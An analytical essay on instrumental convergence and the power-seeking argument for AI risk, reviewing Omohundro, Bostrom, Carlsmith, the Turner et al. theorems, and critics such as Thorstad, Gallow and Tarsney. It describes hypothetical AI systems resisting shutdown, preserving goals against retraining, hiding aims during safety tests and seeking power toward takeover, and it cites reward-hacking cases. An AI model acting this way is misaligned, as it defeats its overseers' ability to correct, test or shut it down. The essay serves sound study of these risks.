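# Does the case for AI risk depend on instrumental convergence?

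## What instrumental convergence claims and what work it does

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with widely different final goals tend to pursue the same means, such as survival, resources and power. It gives a reason to fear a very capable AI system even if nobody has given it a hostile goal, because whatever its goal, the system will probably try to keep running and gain resources. Many people on both sides of the debate treat this claim as the foundation of the case for AI risk. Philosophers have recently raised serious objections to it, which raises the question of how much of the case would fail if the claim were false.

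### Agents, goals and misalignment

An AI agent is a system that makes plans in pursuit of an objective and acts on them, using some model of how the world will respond. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) uses the central example of a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then goes. By that standard, a thermostat is not a planner, but the Go-playing program AlphaGo is, though it plans only within the game.

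A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with something else. For example, money would help both a person who hopes to open a bakery and one who hopes to sail round the world. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) apply the same point to AI. A system whose only goal was to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants or to pay for computers that search for proofs.

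An AI system is misaligned if it has goals, or behaves in ways, that its developers and users did not intend and would not want. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent rather than misaligned, since it was still trying to do its job. Carlsmith compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company, and incompetence to an employee giving a bad presentation. Misalignment also comes in degrees. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned. One common form of misalignment is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a task's measure of success in a way its designers did not intend. In a case Carlsmith cites, developers wanted a system to complete a boat race and rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the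 course, but it learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out alongside instrumental convergence, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence need not be wise or kind. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gives the example of one that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi. The thesis concerns only what is possible, so we can't use it to predict what a superintelligence would do. Bostrom offers three ways to make such predictions. If the designers are competent, we can look at the goal they meant to give the system. If the system was copied from a human brain, we can look at that person's motives. And if we know almost nothing about its goals,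 we can use instrumental convergence, which concerns what would be useful for nearly any goal.

### Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's list

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument first. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro explained the reasoning in a conference talk in March 2008, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), using the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

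The argument starts with self-improvement. A system that makes its own software more efficient will do better at its goal for the rest of its existence, so it has a strong reason to try. But a careless change might alter the goal, so the system also has reason to work out exactly what its goal is before changing anything. Omohundro expected it to write the goal down as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number according to how desirable it is. It also has reason to make its preferences consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in circles. A result in economics holds that an agent without such exploitable flaws behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes, with each weighted by the probability the agent gives it.

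A chess robot can't play chess once someone switches it off, so it will act to stay on. Space, time, energy and matter all help it play, so it will gather them, and nothing in its goal counts against harming bystanders. Omohundro says the result would be like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". His *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces the argument to the point about the off switch. A version in Scientific American describes a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee, which has an incentive to disable its own off switch because it can't fetch coffee when it is off.

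The words "unless explicitly counteracted" leave much open. Omohundro kept the condition in a later restatement, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), and concluded that engineers must design these systems with great care. He was more pessimistic about self-improvement, because he thought a system clever enough to seek it would treat any barrier as a problem to solve.

Bostrom gave the idea its name and its standard definition. He wrote that certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His book *Superintelligence* (2014) used nearly the same wording and reached many more readers. The 2012 paper lists five such things: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and resources. For software, Bostrom considers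 stable goals more basic than survival, since a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops. Even a modest goal might not limit how many resources an agent acquires. An agent built to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check the count, and then to check the check, as long as it didn't have to sacrifice anything it cared about.

Bostrom qualifies the thesis himself. An agent might rewrite its goals to win a partner's trust, or decide that more knowledge is not worth the effort of acquiring it. If it has no easy way to gather resources, it may find that gathering them isn't worthwhile. Rivals of similar strength also complicate the prediction, and he admits that nobody fully understands how. He predicts unlimited resource acquisition only in a special case, a superintelligence with no serious opposition. The conduct he predicts therefore depends on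 what the agent can do without being stopped. Even the pi calculator cooperates with people for as long as cooperation yields the most digits, and turns on them once it expects more digits from destroying humanity.

### From useful to catastrophic

Bostrom's definition moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Thorstad, a philosopher and critic of the argument, separates these two claims and adds a third that is stronger than either.

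The weak convergence claim is that survival, resources or power would help an agent achieve most goals it might have. The chess robot example makes this plausible. A further claim, which Thorstad calls Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents will actually pursue these things. The strong convergence claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

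Thorstad uses himself to illustrate the gap. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he is glad to receive a monthly salary, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, hardly anyone pursues control of the world. To establish the strong claim, one has to show that AI agents would care so little about the consequences that they would accept the ruin of humanity to gain power.

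Carlsmith considers the objection that people don't seem especially hungry for power, and replies that their circumstances hold them back. Their abilities roughly match those of their neighbours, the law constrains them, and many ways of gaining power violate their ethics. Few people find it worth devoting their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

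These examples are compatible, because collecting the cheque takes only a short walk and hurts nobody, while the robbery has victims. Carlsmith's case suggests that much human restraint exists because power is hard to get, and would weaken if power became easier to get. Thorstad's suggests that some restraint would survive even if getting power took no effort, because it comes from caring about other things. Carlsmith and Thorstad disagree about how much of this second kind of restraint an AI system with flawed goals would have.

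Some experimental evidence supports the weaker claims. Carlsmith describes work in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world containing blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. The agents still learned to seize the blocks and ramps and lock them in place, because control of these objects decided who won. The experiment has little bearing on the strong claim, because each agent had one goal and no competing values and, as Carlsmith notes, the trainers were not trying to discourage the behaviour. *AI prediction case study 5*, an earlier assessment of Omohundro's paper, similarly distinguished the claim that a generic AI design could end up with these drives from the claim that it very likely would. It judged that Omohundro had given strong evidence for the first claim.

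### Carlsmith's six premises

Instrumental convergence supports an argument for disaster only when combined with other premises. The power-seeking argument is that misaligned AI systems will seek power over people and thereby cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Carlsmith's version, which critics criticize most often, has six premises, all about the period up to 2070. Thorstad's labels for them are useful.

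1. Possibility: it becomes feasible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, that understand what power over people would bring them, and that beat the best humans at some tasks which confer power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy.
2. Incentives: people have strong reasons to build and deploy such systems.
3. Alignment Difficulty: it is much harder to build systems of this kind that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
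4. Power-Seeking: some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Disempowerment: this grows until more or less the whole of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe.

Each premise assumes the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. In 2021 Carlsmith put Possibility at about 65 percent and the whole chain at about 5 percent, which implies a combined probability of about 8 percent for the other five premises, given Possibility. A year later he had raised the total to more than 10 percent. Halving the probability of any one premise, with the rest unchanged, halves the total. The total covers one route to disaster, and Carlsmith says explicitly that there are other ways to worry about AI, including about existential catastrophe.

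Instrumental convergence supports two of the premises, Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking. Possibility and Incentives are matters of technology and economics. In Thorstad's reconstruction, Power-Seeking rests on the idea that power is valuable to agents with many different goals, and Alignment Difficulty rests on the idea that it is hard to find useful goals that power would not help achieve. Carlsmith's own version is that if a capable planning system misbehaves at all in pursuit of a flawed objective, we should by default expect it to seek power in unintended ways too. He presents this as an empirical generalisation that could turn out false, and lists it among the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

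Instrumental convergence matters to the case for AI risk because it could lead a system with flawed objectives to resist correction. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power only to town A during certain storms. Town B suffers, perhaps badly, but engineers notice and fix the fault, and the future of humanity is never at risk. If the system also broke into other computers to get more processing power for its calculations, and resisted being taken off the grid, the engineers would have to overcome its opposition to fix the same flaw.

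Instrumental convergence is a reason to expect an AI with a wrong goal to come into conflict with people, whatever that goal is. The argument applies even to a goal that has nothing to do with people, such as counting grains of sand. Without convergence, a forecaster would have to explain separately why each wrong goal leads to conflict.

Instrumental convergence also explains why ordinary repair methods might fail. Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination, though hard to clean up, isn't trying to spread. By contrast, a planning system with something to lose could hide its aims during a safety test because passing serves those aims, in which case testers would learn very little from a good result. Engineers made aircraft safe partly by learning from crashes, but learning from failures works badly when a system conceals them.

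Power-seeking would also make the harm permanent. If a system does not seek power, it can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and people can usually step in before the harm spreads. A system that gains power and defends it becomes harder to remove over time. For this reason, Carlsmith regards power-seeking as the most salient route from unintended AI behaviour to existential catastrophe. He finds it much harder to see why people wouldn't contain other kinds of failure in time.

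AI systems could also seek power for reasons unrelated to instrumental convergence. A system might come to value power for its own sake because power was correlated with good performance in training. Carlsmith mentions this possibility but sets it aside. People might also deliberately give an AI system power-seeking goals. Bales and colleagues note in a footnote that the problem would then not depend on convergence. Refuting the convergence claim would therefore remove the usual support for Power-Seeking, but the premise may still be true.

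### Superintelligence is a separate assumption

Discussions of AI risk often conflate instrumental convergence with superintelligence, partly because Bostrom introduced his thesis with superintelligent agents in mind. The classic case for AI risk uses both. *The Problem* (2024) sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism. It holds that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction.

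Carlsmith sets a lower bar, requiring only that systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power. He chose it because a specialist can be dangerous too. For example, a system that excels at breaking into computers and copying itself could spread widely even if it were good at nothing else. Bales and colleagues describe two further ways for AI systems to acquire power without exceptional intelligence. Software is easy to copy, so a very large population of merely capable systems might prevail by cooperating. People might also hand over power because the systems are useful, as a military does when it gives AI control of its drones.

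### Force, and a test of independence

Arguments for AI risk differ in force as well as soundness. An argument's force is what it supports about how likely a danger is, how bad and lasting it would be, and how hard it is to avert. Removing instrumental convergence from the power-seeking argument barely changes the likelihood of some misaligned behaviour, since the boat in the racing game went round in circles without seeking power. It does weaken the case that the harm would be severe and hard to avert, because the argument no longer explains why the harm should last or why people could not stop it.

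Whether a given danger depends on instrumental convergence is therefore partly a matter of degree, and the independence test consists of four questions:

1. Does any step of the argument depend on instrumental convergence, and if so, on the weak claim or the strong one?
2. Does any step depend on superintelligence?
3. What evidence carries the steps instead?
4. How much force remains?

An argument can easily pass the first two questions and still be weak, so the other two are needed. For example, misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system that works as they ask. It doesn't require the system to have unintended goals, so the case for misuse risk doesn't depend on instrumental convergence. Judging whether a particular kind of misuse could kill millions, or whether ordinary policing could stop it, requires evidence about that kind of misuse.

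Carlsmith's argument does not depend on superintelligence, but its support for Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking relies on instrumental convergence. If the weak claim is true, a misaligned system has a motive to seek power. Thorstad argues that getting from that motive to the permanent disempowerment of humanity requires the strong claim, which he does not think its defenders have established.

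## What the critics of the power-seeking argument have shown

Omohundro and Bostrom defended instrumental convergence with examples such as the chess robot and the pi calculator. Such examples can show that power would help a particular agent, but not that it would help most agents or that most agents would pursue it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to prove a general claim of this kind mathematically, and much of the recent criticism concerns how widely its result applies.

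### Counting the goals that favour survival

The proof uses a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent in reinforcement learning (the training of AI systems by reward). The model has a finite set of states, which are the situations the agent could be in. The agent's actions move it from state to state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less according to a discount rate between 0 and 1. At a rate of 0, only the next state's reward counts, while at a rate of 1 the goal is the highest average reward over the long run, so only where the agent ends up matters.

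Suppose an agent of this last kind can either shut down or enter a room and settle in one of two places there, A or B. All three outcomes are permanent. There are six ways to rank shutdown, A and B from best to worst, and shutdown comes first in only two. In the other four, the agent enters the room. If the room had 99 places instead of two, the agent would enter it under 99 percent of the possible rankings. This is true even if the agent has no fear of shutdown, because the room offers more places to end up.

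The theorem generalises this counting. We start with any reward function, say 10 for shutdown, 5 for A and 1 for B, and list every permutation, or way of assigning those three numbers to the three states. Swapping the rewards for shutdown and A turns each permutation that favours shutdown into one that favours the room. In our example, the swap gives 5 to shutdown, 10 to A and 1 to B. Each permutation that favours shutdown yields a different one that favours the room, so at least as many favour the room as favour shutdown. Here more favour the room, because the permutations that give 10 to B also favour it and aren't produced by these swaps. The same reasoning applies whenever the region one action leads to contains a copy of the region another leads to, meaning that we can relabel the states so that everything the agent could do in the smaller region is also possible in the larger one.

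Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it like this:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is a state, γ is the discount rate, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from s. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. The entrance to the two-place room has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. If the room had 99 places, the entrance's power would be 0.99.

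The video game Pac-Man is a less artificial example. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a "game over" state and stays there. A player who avoids the ghost can still reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. If we keep the rules but change what earns reward, staying alive is optimal for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

The result does not follow simply from defining power as the ability to get what one wants. In one of the paper's environments, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3. Going north-east is nevertheless optimal with a probability of 2/3, because going north, although it keeps more options open, is a detour for most goals.

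"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" states that its results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power, and it leaves open when power-seeking would disempower anyone else. It conjectures, but doesn't prove, that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. It also notes that AI designers try to choose good reward functions, so some permutations of a reward function are more likely to occur in practice than others.

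### Agents that are not optimal

Real AI systems rarely follow optimal policies, so measuring their power by what an optimal policy would achieve can overstate it. Some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues use this example in an appendix, where they sketch a second measure of power based on the best policy the agent knows about.

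A more basic objection is that the optimal policy may be irrelevant to behaviour. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, and the best possible brain for that purpose would presumably contain an enormous amount of knowledge at birth, but we can infer almost nothing from this about what people do. Similarly, training selects an AI system for reward, but the system acts on the goals and habits it picked up during training, which may differ from the reward function. Turner at first resisted this objection but later accepted it and called his failure to listen a serious error. He still thinks the theorems are informative about the goals that an agent uses in its own planning, but not about optimal policies for the reward function that trained it.

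Instrumental convergence has always been a claim about an agent's goals. To apply the theorem to a trained system, we would need to know what kinds of goals training tends to produce, and the theorem does not cover training.

### Shutdown, Dreamland and the old lady

Thorstad raises three objections to using the theorem to support the strong convergence claim. The first is that the theorem concerns the wrong behaviour, because an agent can avoid shutdown without setting out to disempower humanity. In the power-seeking argument, resistance to shutdown explains why people couldn't simply switch off a system that was already trying to take over, but not why the system would try.

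A proof of the conjecture about resources could fill this gap, but Thorstad doubts that the theorem gives the conjecture much support. An agent that likes to keep its options open might want to keep people around, because a world without them has fewer agents to interact with. Power in the theorem's sense is just a good position from which to achieve one's goals, so an agent that wants to benefit humanity or save the whales would seek it too.

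This objection shows that the theorem does not prove the strong claim. The theorem still has some value, because an agent that avoids shutdown, like the grid system in Carlsmith's example, is harder to correct whatever its goal.

Thorstad's second objection is that the threat would be easy to remove. Suppose designers give the agent access to Dreamland, a large network of states that it can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. Adding 1,000 such end states to the example with shutdown and 99 places in the room makes 1,100 in all, and a Dreamland state comes first in about 91 percent of rankings. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would go to Dreamland.

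A defender of the theorem could accept this conclusion, but then a simple trick would solve the problem. The defender could more naturally reply that a sensible agent would regard a thousand ways of counting sheep as much the same, so their number wouldn't attract it. But this reply undermines the original count. If the number of states in Dreamland doesn't matter, it is unclear why the number of places in the room should. An agent built to cure cancer would presumably ignore Dreamland because it couldn't do cancer research there. That prediction, however, depends on knowing the agent's goal, which the counting argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

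The third objection, which Thorstad calls motivational inertness, goes further. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of all the ways to assign these four values to the four outcomes, three-quarters make a crime the best choice. That doesn't mean he was lucky to turn out law-abiding, because his upbringing and capacity for moral learning made some assignments far more likely than others. Adding more possible crimes to the list wouldn't make him more likely to commit one. Similarly, most permutations of an AI system's values might favour avoiding shutdown, but that is little evidence of what a system will favour if its developers trained it to have particular values.

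### How wrong would an AI system's goals have to be?

Defenders of the strong claim can drop the theorem and argue instead that because training is difficult, developers will deploy misaligned systems, which will seek power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad replies that a small misalignment isn't enough to cause this. The system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighed the loss of humanity's future.

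Training has gone wrong in plenty of real cases. One system, rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any. Another learned to open chests with keys and then, in an environment full of keys, collected the keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts these cases but notes that many involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the degree of error the strong claim requires.

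Thorstad also considers a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to run more trials. He put the idea to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it refused, explaining that the point of curing cancer was to save lives. Thorstad concludes that a system with this much understanding of human morality is less likely to take a badly worded instruction literally.

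The exchange is evidence against the idea that a machine can't grasp what people meant. It is weaker evidence about what a system would do, since the model was answering a hypothetical question and had nothing to gain from the plan. A system can also understand what people want without caring about it, as the orthogonality thesis suggests. Thorstad's argument therefore shows that defenders need evidence about how far goals go wrong in capable systems, but it doesn't settle what that evidence would show.

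### What survives if desires are random

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants defenders much more than Thorstad does. In *Instrumental Convergence?* (a draft of the paper now titled *Instrumental Divergence*), he supposes that we know nothing about what a superintelligent agent, Sia, wants. He therefore treats her desires as a random draw from all possible desires, where a desire assigns a number to every way the world might turn out. He then asks whether rationality alone makes some choices more likely than others.

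Gallow first disputes the inference that an agent will pursue whatever would be useful to it. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because the money isn't worth the time and the risk of failure. A defender might reply that a superintelligence, Sia, could get rich with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about Sia's desires after all. If she only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the milk.

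Gallow finds that random desires do produce three biases. First, Sia will tend to prefer choices that leave less to chance. Suppose she can bring about any of three outcomes for certain, which she values at 10, 4 and 1, or take a gamble that gives each an equal chance. The gamble is worth 5 on average, so she does better by choosing the first outcome directly. Whatever the numbers, an average can't be higher than the best value in it. Sia will also tend to keep her present desires, as Bostrom predicted, and to prefer choices that give her more choices later.

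Gallow argues that the last of these differs from power-seeking, though it sounds similar, because staying alive or gaining resources gives an agent more choices only in some situations. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or better thinking. The biases he does find are modest. They make a choice more likely than it would be if Sia picked at random, but it may still be less than 50% likely.

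Gallow's result depends heavily on the assumption that an AI's goals are random, which he adopts for the sake of argument and thinks is open to doubt. Developers train AI systems to do useful work in the world, and money, computing power and continued operation help with most useful work. Realistic goals could therefore produce more convergence than random ones. They could also include a concern for people, which random goals would almost never do. We can't determine from decision theory which effect is larger, and Gallow concludes that identifying the dangers of AI requires "less speculation and more careful empirical work".

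### Power matters more when there is more of it to be had

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea against Gallow and Thorstad. He observes that they mostly argue that convergence lacks support, not that it is false. He agrees that the existing theorems are limited, because they assume particular kinds of environment and a particular kind of goal, a sum of rewards over time. In his more general model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome, and it may value the outcomes in any way, as long as it maximises expected utility.

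In this setting, Tarsney shows that power, on several definitions, is a convergent instrumental goal. But he also proves that no such goal can rank every pair of options. Suppose an agent can either have a guaranteed choice between two outcomes or take a gamble that will probably let it choose among ten but might leave it with only one. An agent that cares about a single outcome far more than the rest may prefer the gamble, while one that would be content with almost anything but dreads a few outcomes may prefer the guaranteed choice. Without knowing something about the agent's goals, we can't say which option gives it more power, so convergence doesn't help us predict which it will choose.

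The prediction improves as an agent gets closer to absolute power. If one option lets an agent bring about every outcome that another does, and more, then no goal makes the first option worse. Absolute power is the extreme case, because it puts every possible outcome within reach. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of attaining absolute or near-absolute power than that of agents with ordinary opportunities. Bostrom similarly limits his claim about unlimited resource acquisition to a superintelligence without serious opposition.

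However, the reasoning applies straightforwardly only if the agent can gain power without giving up anything it cares about. If an agent minds harming people and can take control only by harming them, then taking control rules out the outcome in which nobody gets hurt, which may be the one it values most. Thorstad's point about the bank robbery therefore still applies when the agent would gain more power. Tarsney's result makes the weak claim more precise and shows where it is most predictive, but the strong claim still depends on how much the agent minds harming people.

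Tarsney doesn't defend the rest of the power-seeking argument. He thinks it also requires that developers can't be confident they have trained any tendency to seek power out of a system before they deploy it, and that a superhuman agent that valued power would be catastrophic. He is unsure how hard alignment will be.

### Does a rational agent protect its goals?

Goal preservation is one of the five items on Bostrom's list, and it matters for safety because an agent that protects its goals would resist retraining. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhyss Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality, which means taking suitable means to the ends one has, doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Suppose a woman is training for a marathon and then stops caring about marathons. She trained while she had the goal, and when she stops training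 she no longer has the end that training served, so at neither time does she fail to take the means to her ends. One might criticise her for giving up a worthwhile goal, but that is a criticism of her ends, and the instrumental convergence thesis concerns only means.

One reply is that some agents can see the change coming. If the runner knew that a pill would destroy her interest in marathons tomorrow, taking it today would make her less likely to finish the race she still wants to run. Similarly, an AI system that learned of its developers' plans to retrain it would choose whether to resist or cooperate while it still had its original goal. The second bias Gallow identifies supports this reply, since he finds that even an agent with random desires tends to make choices that preserve them.

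The timing objection is more persuasive about an agent that simply drifts away from a goal or drops it without first choosing whether to keep it. Other exceptions to goal preservation don't depend on timing. Gallow imagines that Sia wants only to press the left-hand of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it makes her want only to press the right-hand button as often as possible, and pressing that one changes her desires back. Changing her goals is then the best way for her to achieve them. These cases show that preserving a goal isn't always rational, but they give developers little assurance that a system with a flawed goal would accept correction.

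### Dangerous plans instead of dangerous goals

Some people who expect disaster from AI say that the danger doesn't depend on what AI systems want. They consider a plan picked at random, with shorter plans more likely, from all the plans that would achieve some enormously difficult feat of technology, such as running a working copy of a human brain on a computer. They argue that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone, because most ways of achieving something so difficult involve taking control of a great many resources and removing anything that might interfere.

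Turner has pointed out that this differs from instrumental convergence, which is the claim that most *goals* favour similar actions. The claim about plans is that most *successful plans* for a hard task are dangerous. He argues that this second claim isn't enough to predict disaster on its own either. The world determines which plans would work and how much harder or less reliable the safe ones are, but the AI system's design determines which plan it picks. A system with a strong aversion to lying will pass over plans that require deceit, even if that makes it more likely to fail. We therefore also have to assume something about how the system searches for plans and what it is willing to sacrifice for success.

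One reply is an analogy with two containers of gas joined by an open sliding door. When you close the door, you won't find more than 55 percent of the gas on one side, because very few arrangements of the molecules are that uneven. In principle, a device that tracked each molecule and moved the door at the right moments could produce an uneven split, but the explanation still holds for an ordinary door. Likewise, if nearly all successful plans are dangerous, that might be the main reason a real system's plan would be dangerous, even though someone could in principle build a system that chose a safe one.

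The reply shows that pointing to the possibility of a safe design isn't enough, but it leaves open whether training resembles an ordinary door or the special device. Developers select for particular behaviour, which suggests that training is more like the device. But they also reward success, and strong selection for success could favour dangerous plans if those are much more common than safe ones. Nobody has measured how common dangerous plans are, and the answer surely varies with the task. For example, there may be few safe ways to outdo all of human science in a month, even though there are many safe ways to book a flight.

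If the claim about plans were true, it would support a case for AI risk even if most goals didn't favour power. A single goal would be enough if it was ambitious and the system pursued it with little restraint. The argument would still depend on very advanced capabilities, because it concerns feats that people can't achieve themselves.

### Is the idea clear enough to be wrong?

The critics discussed so far try to state instrumental convergence precisely and then test it. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, doubts that this can be done. Arepo, a pseudonymous writer who disclaims expertise in the field, argues that people have used the term so loosely that it may never have amounted to a meaningful prediction about the world, and suspects that no definition could fix this. Arepo thinks that, on the most charitable reading, the idea predicts AI behaviour much less well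 than a good general model should. Arepo also groups it with other sweeping predictions made before there was any evidence, most of which turned out badly.

The charge of vagueness has some merit, because Bostrom's definition combines two claims. Arepo's own summary adds that the best outcome for an arbitrary agent is unlikely to leave humans in control, which is much closer to the strong claim than to anything in Bostrom's definition. People who use one name for all these claims can defend the modest version when challenged and rely on the alarming one otherwise. Gallow makes a similar complaint about the phrase "will be incentivised", which can mean either that something would be useful to an agent or that it would be rational for the agent to pursue it.

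But a term can be vague in common use and still have precise versions. Tarsney and Gallow each define one and prove results about it, including some that count against the usual list of convergent goals. They could not have done this if the idea were incoherent. Arepo's claim that the idea predicts too little is better supported, since Tarsney also finds that it often fails to rank an agent's options. The poor record of similar predictions is a reason to start with low confidence, but not a substitute for examining the argument.

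Arepo also worries that belief in instrumental convergence does harm by distracting people from better work or encouraging warlike and nationalistic attitudes. That would be a reason for people to use the idea carefully, but not evidence that it is false.

### What the power-seeking argument loses

The strong convergence claim is left without a proof. The theorem of Turner and colleagues covers only optimal agents and doesn't address whether they would disempower people, and Gallow shows that even complete ignorance of an agent's desires doesn't justify expecting it to preserve itself or acquire resources. This affects Carlsmith's argument less, because it never relied on a theorem. But support for Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking now has to come from evidence about how training shapes an AI system's goals.

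The critics have given less reason to doubt the weak claim. Gallow finds it plausible for some items on Bostrom's list, and Thorstad's objections concern the strong claim. A system with a flawed objective could therefore still have a reason to seek power or avoid shutdown, and whether it acted on that reason would depend on its other goals.

None of the critics has proved that advanced AI systems will be safe. Thorstad's example of the old lady shows why a good upbringing matters more than the number of possible crimes, but it does not show that developers will give AI systems the equivalent of a good upbringing.

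## Why rejecting the claim is taken for rejecting AI risk

Gallow, Thorstad and Tarsney examine one argument for disaster, and none of them concludes that AI is safe. But in public debate, people who reject instrumental convergence often dismiss most other AI dangers too, and people who worry about AI often defend the claim as though the whole case for AI risk depended on it. A September 2019 Facebook argument among some of the best-known researchers in the field shows how this happens.

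### The 2019 debate

The argument began with *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article by Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. They wrote that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two went together in our evolution because intelligence helped primates gain status and reproduce. But they argued that intelligence is only a means to a goal and doesn't create a wish to dominate any more than horns do. Orangutans, for example, are very intelligent but live largely alone. AI systems never went through natural selection, so Zador and LeCun saw no reason for them to have a survival instinct.

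This argument has a gap, because natural selection may not be the only way an agent comes to protect itself. Omohundro's chess robot has no survival instinct, yet it resists being switched off. *The Selfish Machine*, a later philosophy paper, describes the optimists as thinking that evolved minds from distant galaxies might threaten us but minds we make would not. If instrumental convergence is true, it applies to both kinds of mind.

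LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where commenters immediately pointed out the gap in its argument. The thread is preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In it, Stuart Russell described a very simple Markov decision process in which a robot gets reward only for fetching coffee. There is a small chance that a human will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The optimal policy is to press the button, even though the robot has no hatred, ambition or fear of death.

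LeCun did not dispute the mathematics. He replied that the robot's interest in survival ends once it has delivered the coffee. Designers would have to be very foolish to leave out safeguards, he said, and they could add new terms to the objective if the robot misbehaved. If all that failed, he argued, machines are vulnerable to physical attack, and people could build a second machine specifically to stop the first. In his view the argument applied only to "a fantasy world" where people clever enough to build superintelligence would be silly enough to give it a moronic objective.

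Zador doubted that a robot would kill a human to avoid being switched off. He argued that a robot with limited power would risk retaliation, and that an all-powerful one could put a force field around its off switch instead. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid.

Russell's example proves less than he suggested because, like the hide-and-seek experiment, it involves agents with one goal and no competing values. It supports the weak convergence claim but leaves the strong one open. LeCun's answer is in effect that people would routinely counteract the tendencies Omohundro described, which Omohundro expected "unless explicitly counteracted". Whether people would do so depends on how engineers and companies behave.

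The best evidence on that question came from Facebook, LeCun's employer. LeCun mentioned that it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He saw this as ordinary correction of a flawed objective, while Russell saw it as proof that a company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. Both descriptions are accurate. But Facebook's software didn't resist the change, so we can't infer from this episode how correction would go with a system that did.

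### How the dispute narrowed

Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, concluded that the disagreement "boils down to whether we can handle the value misalignment problem". He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success and that Russell would not. The discussion had therefore moved on from whether machines would have an instinct to dominate, but it was still almost entirely about machines that turn against people rather than the many other dangers the article had raised.

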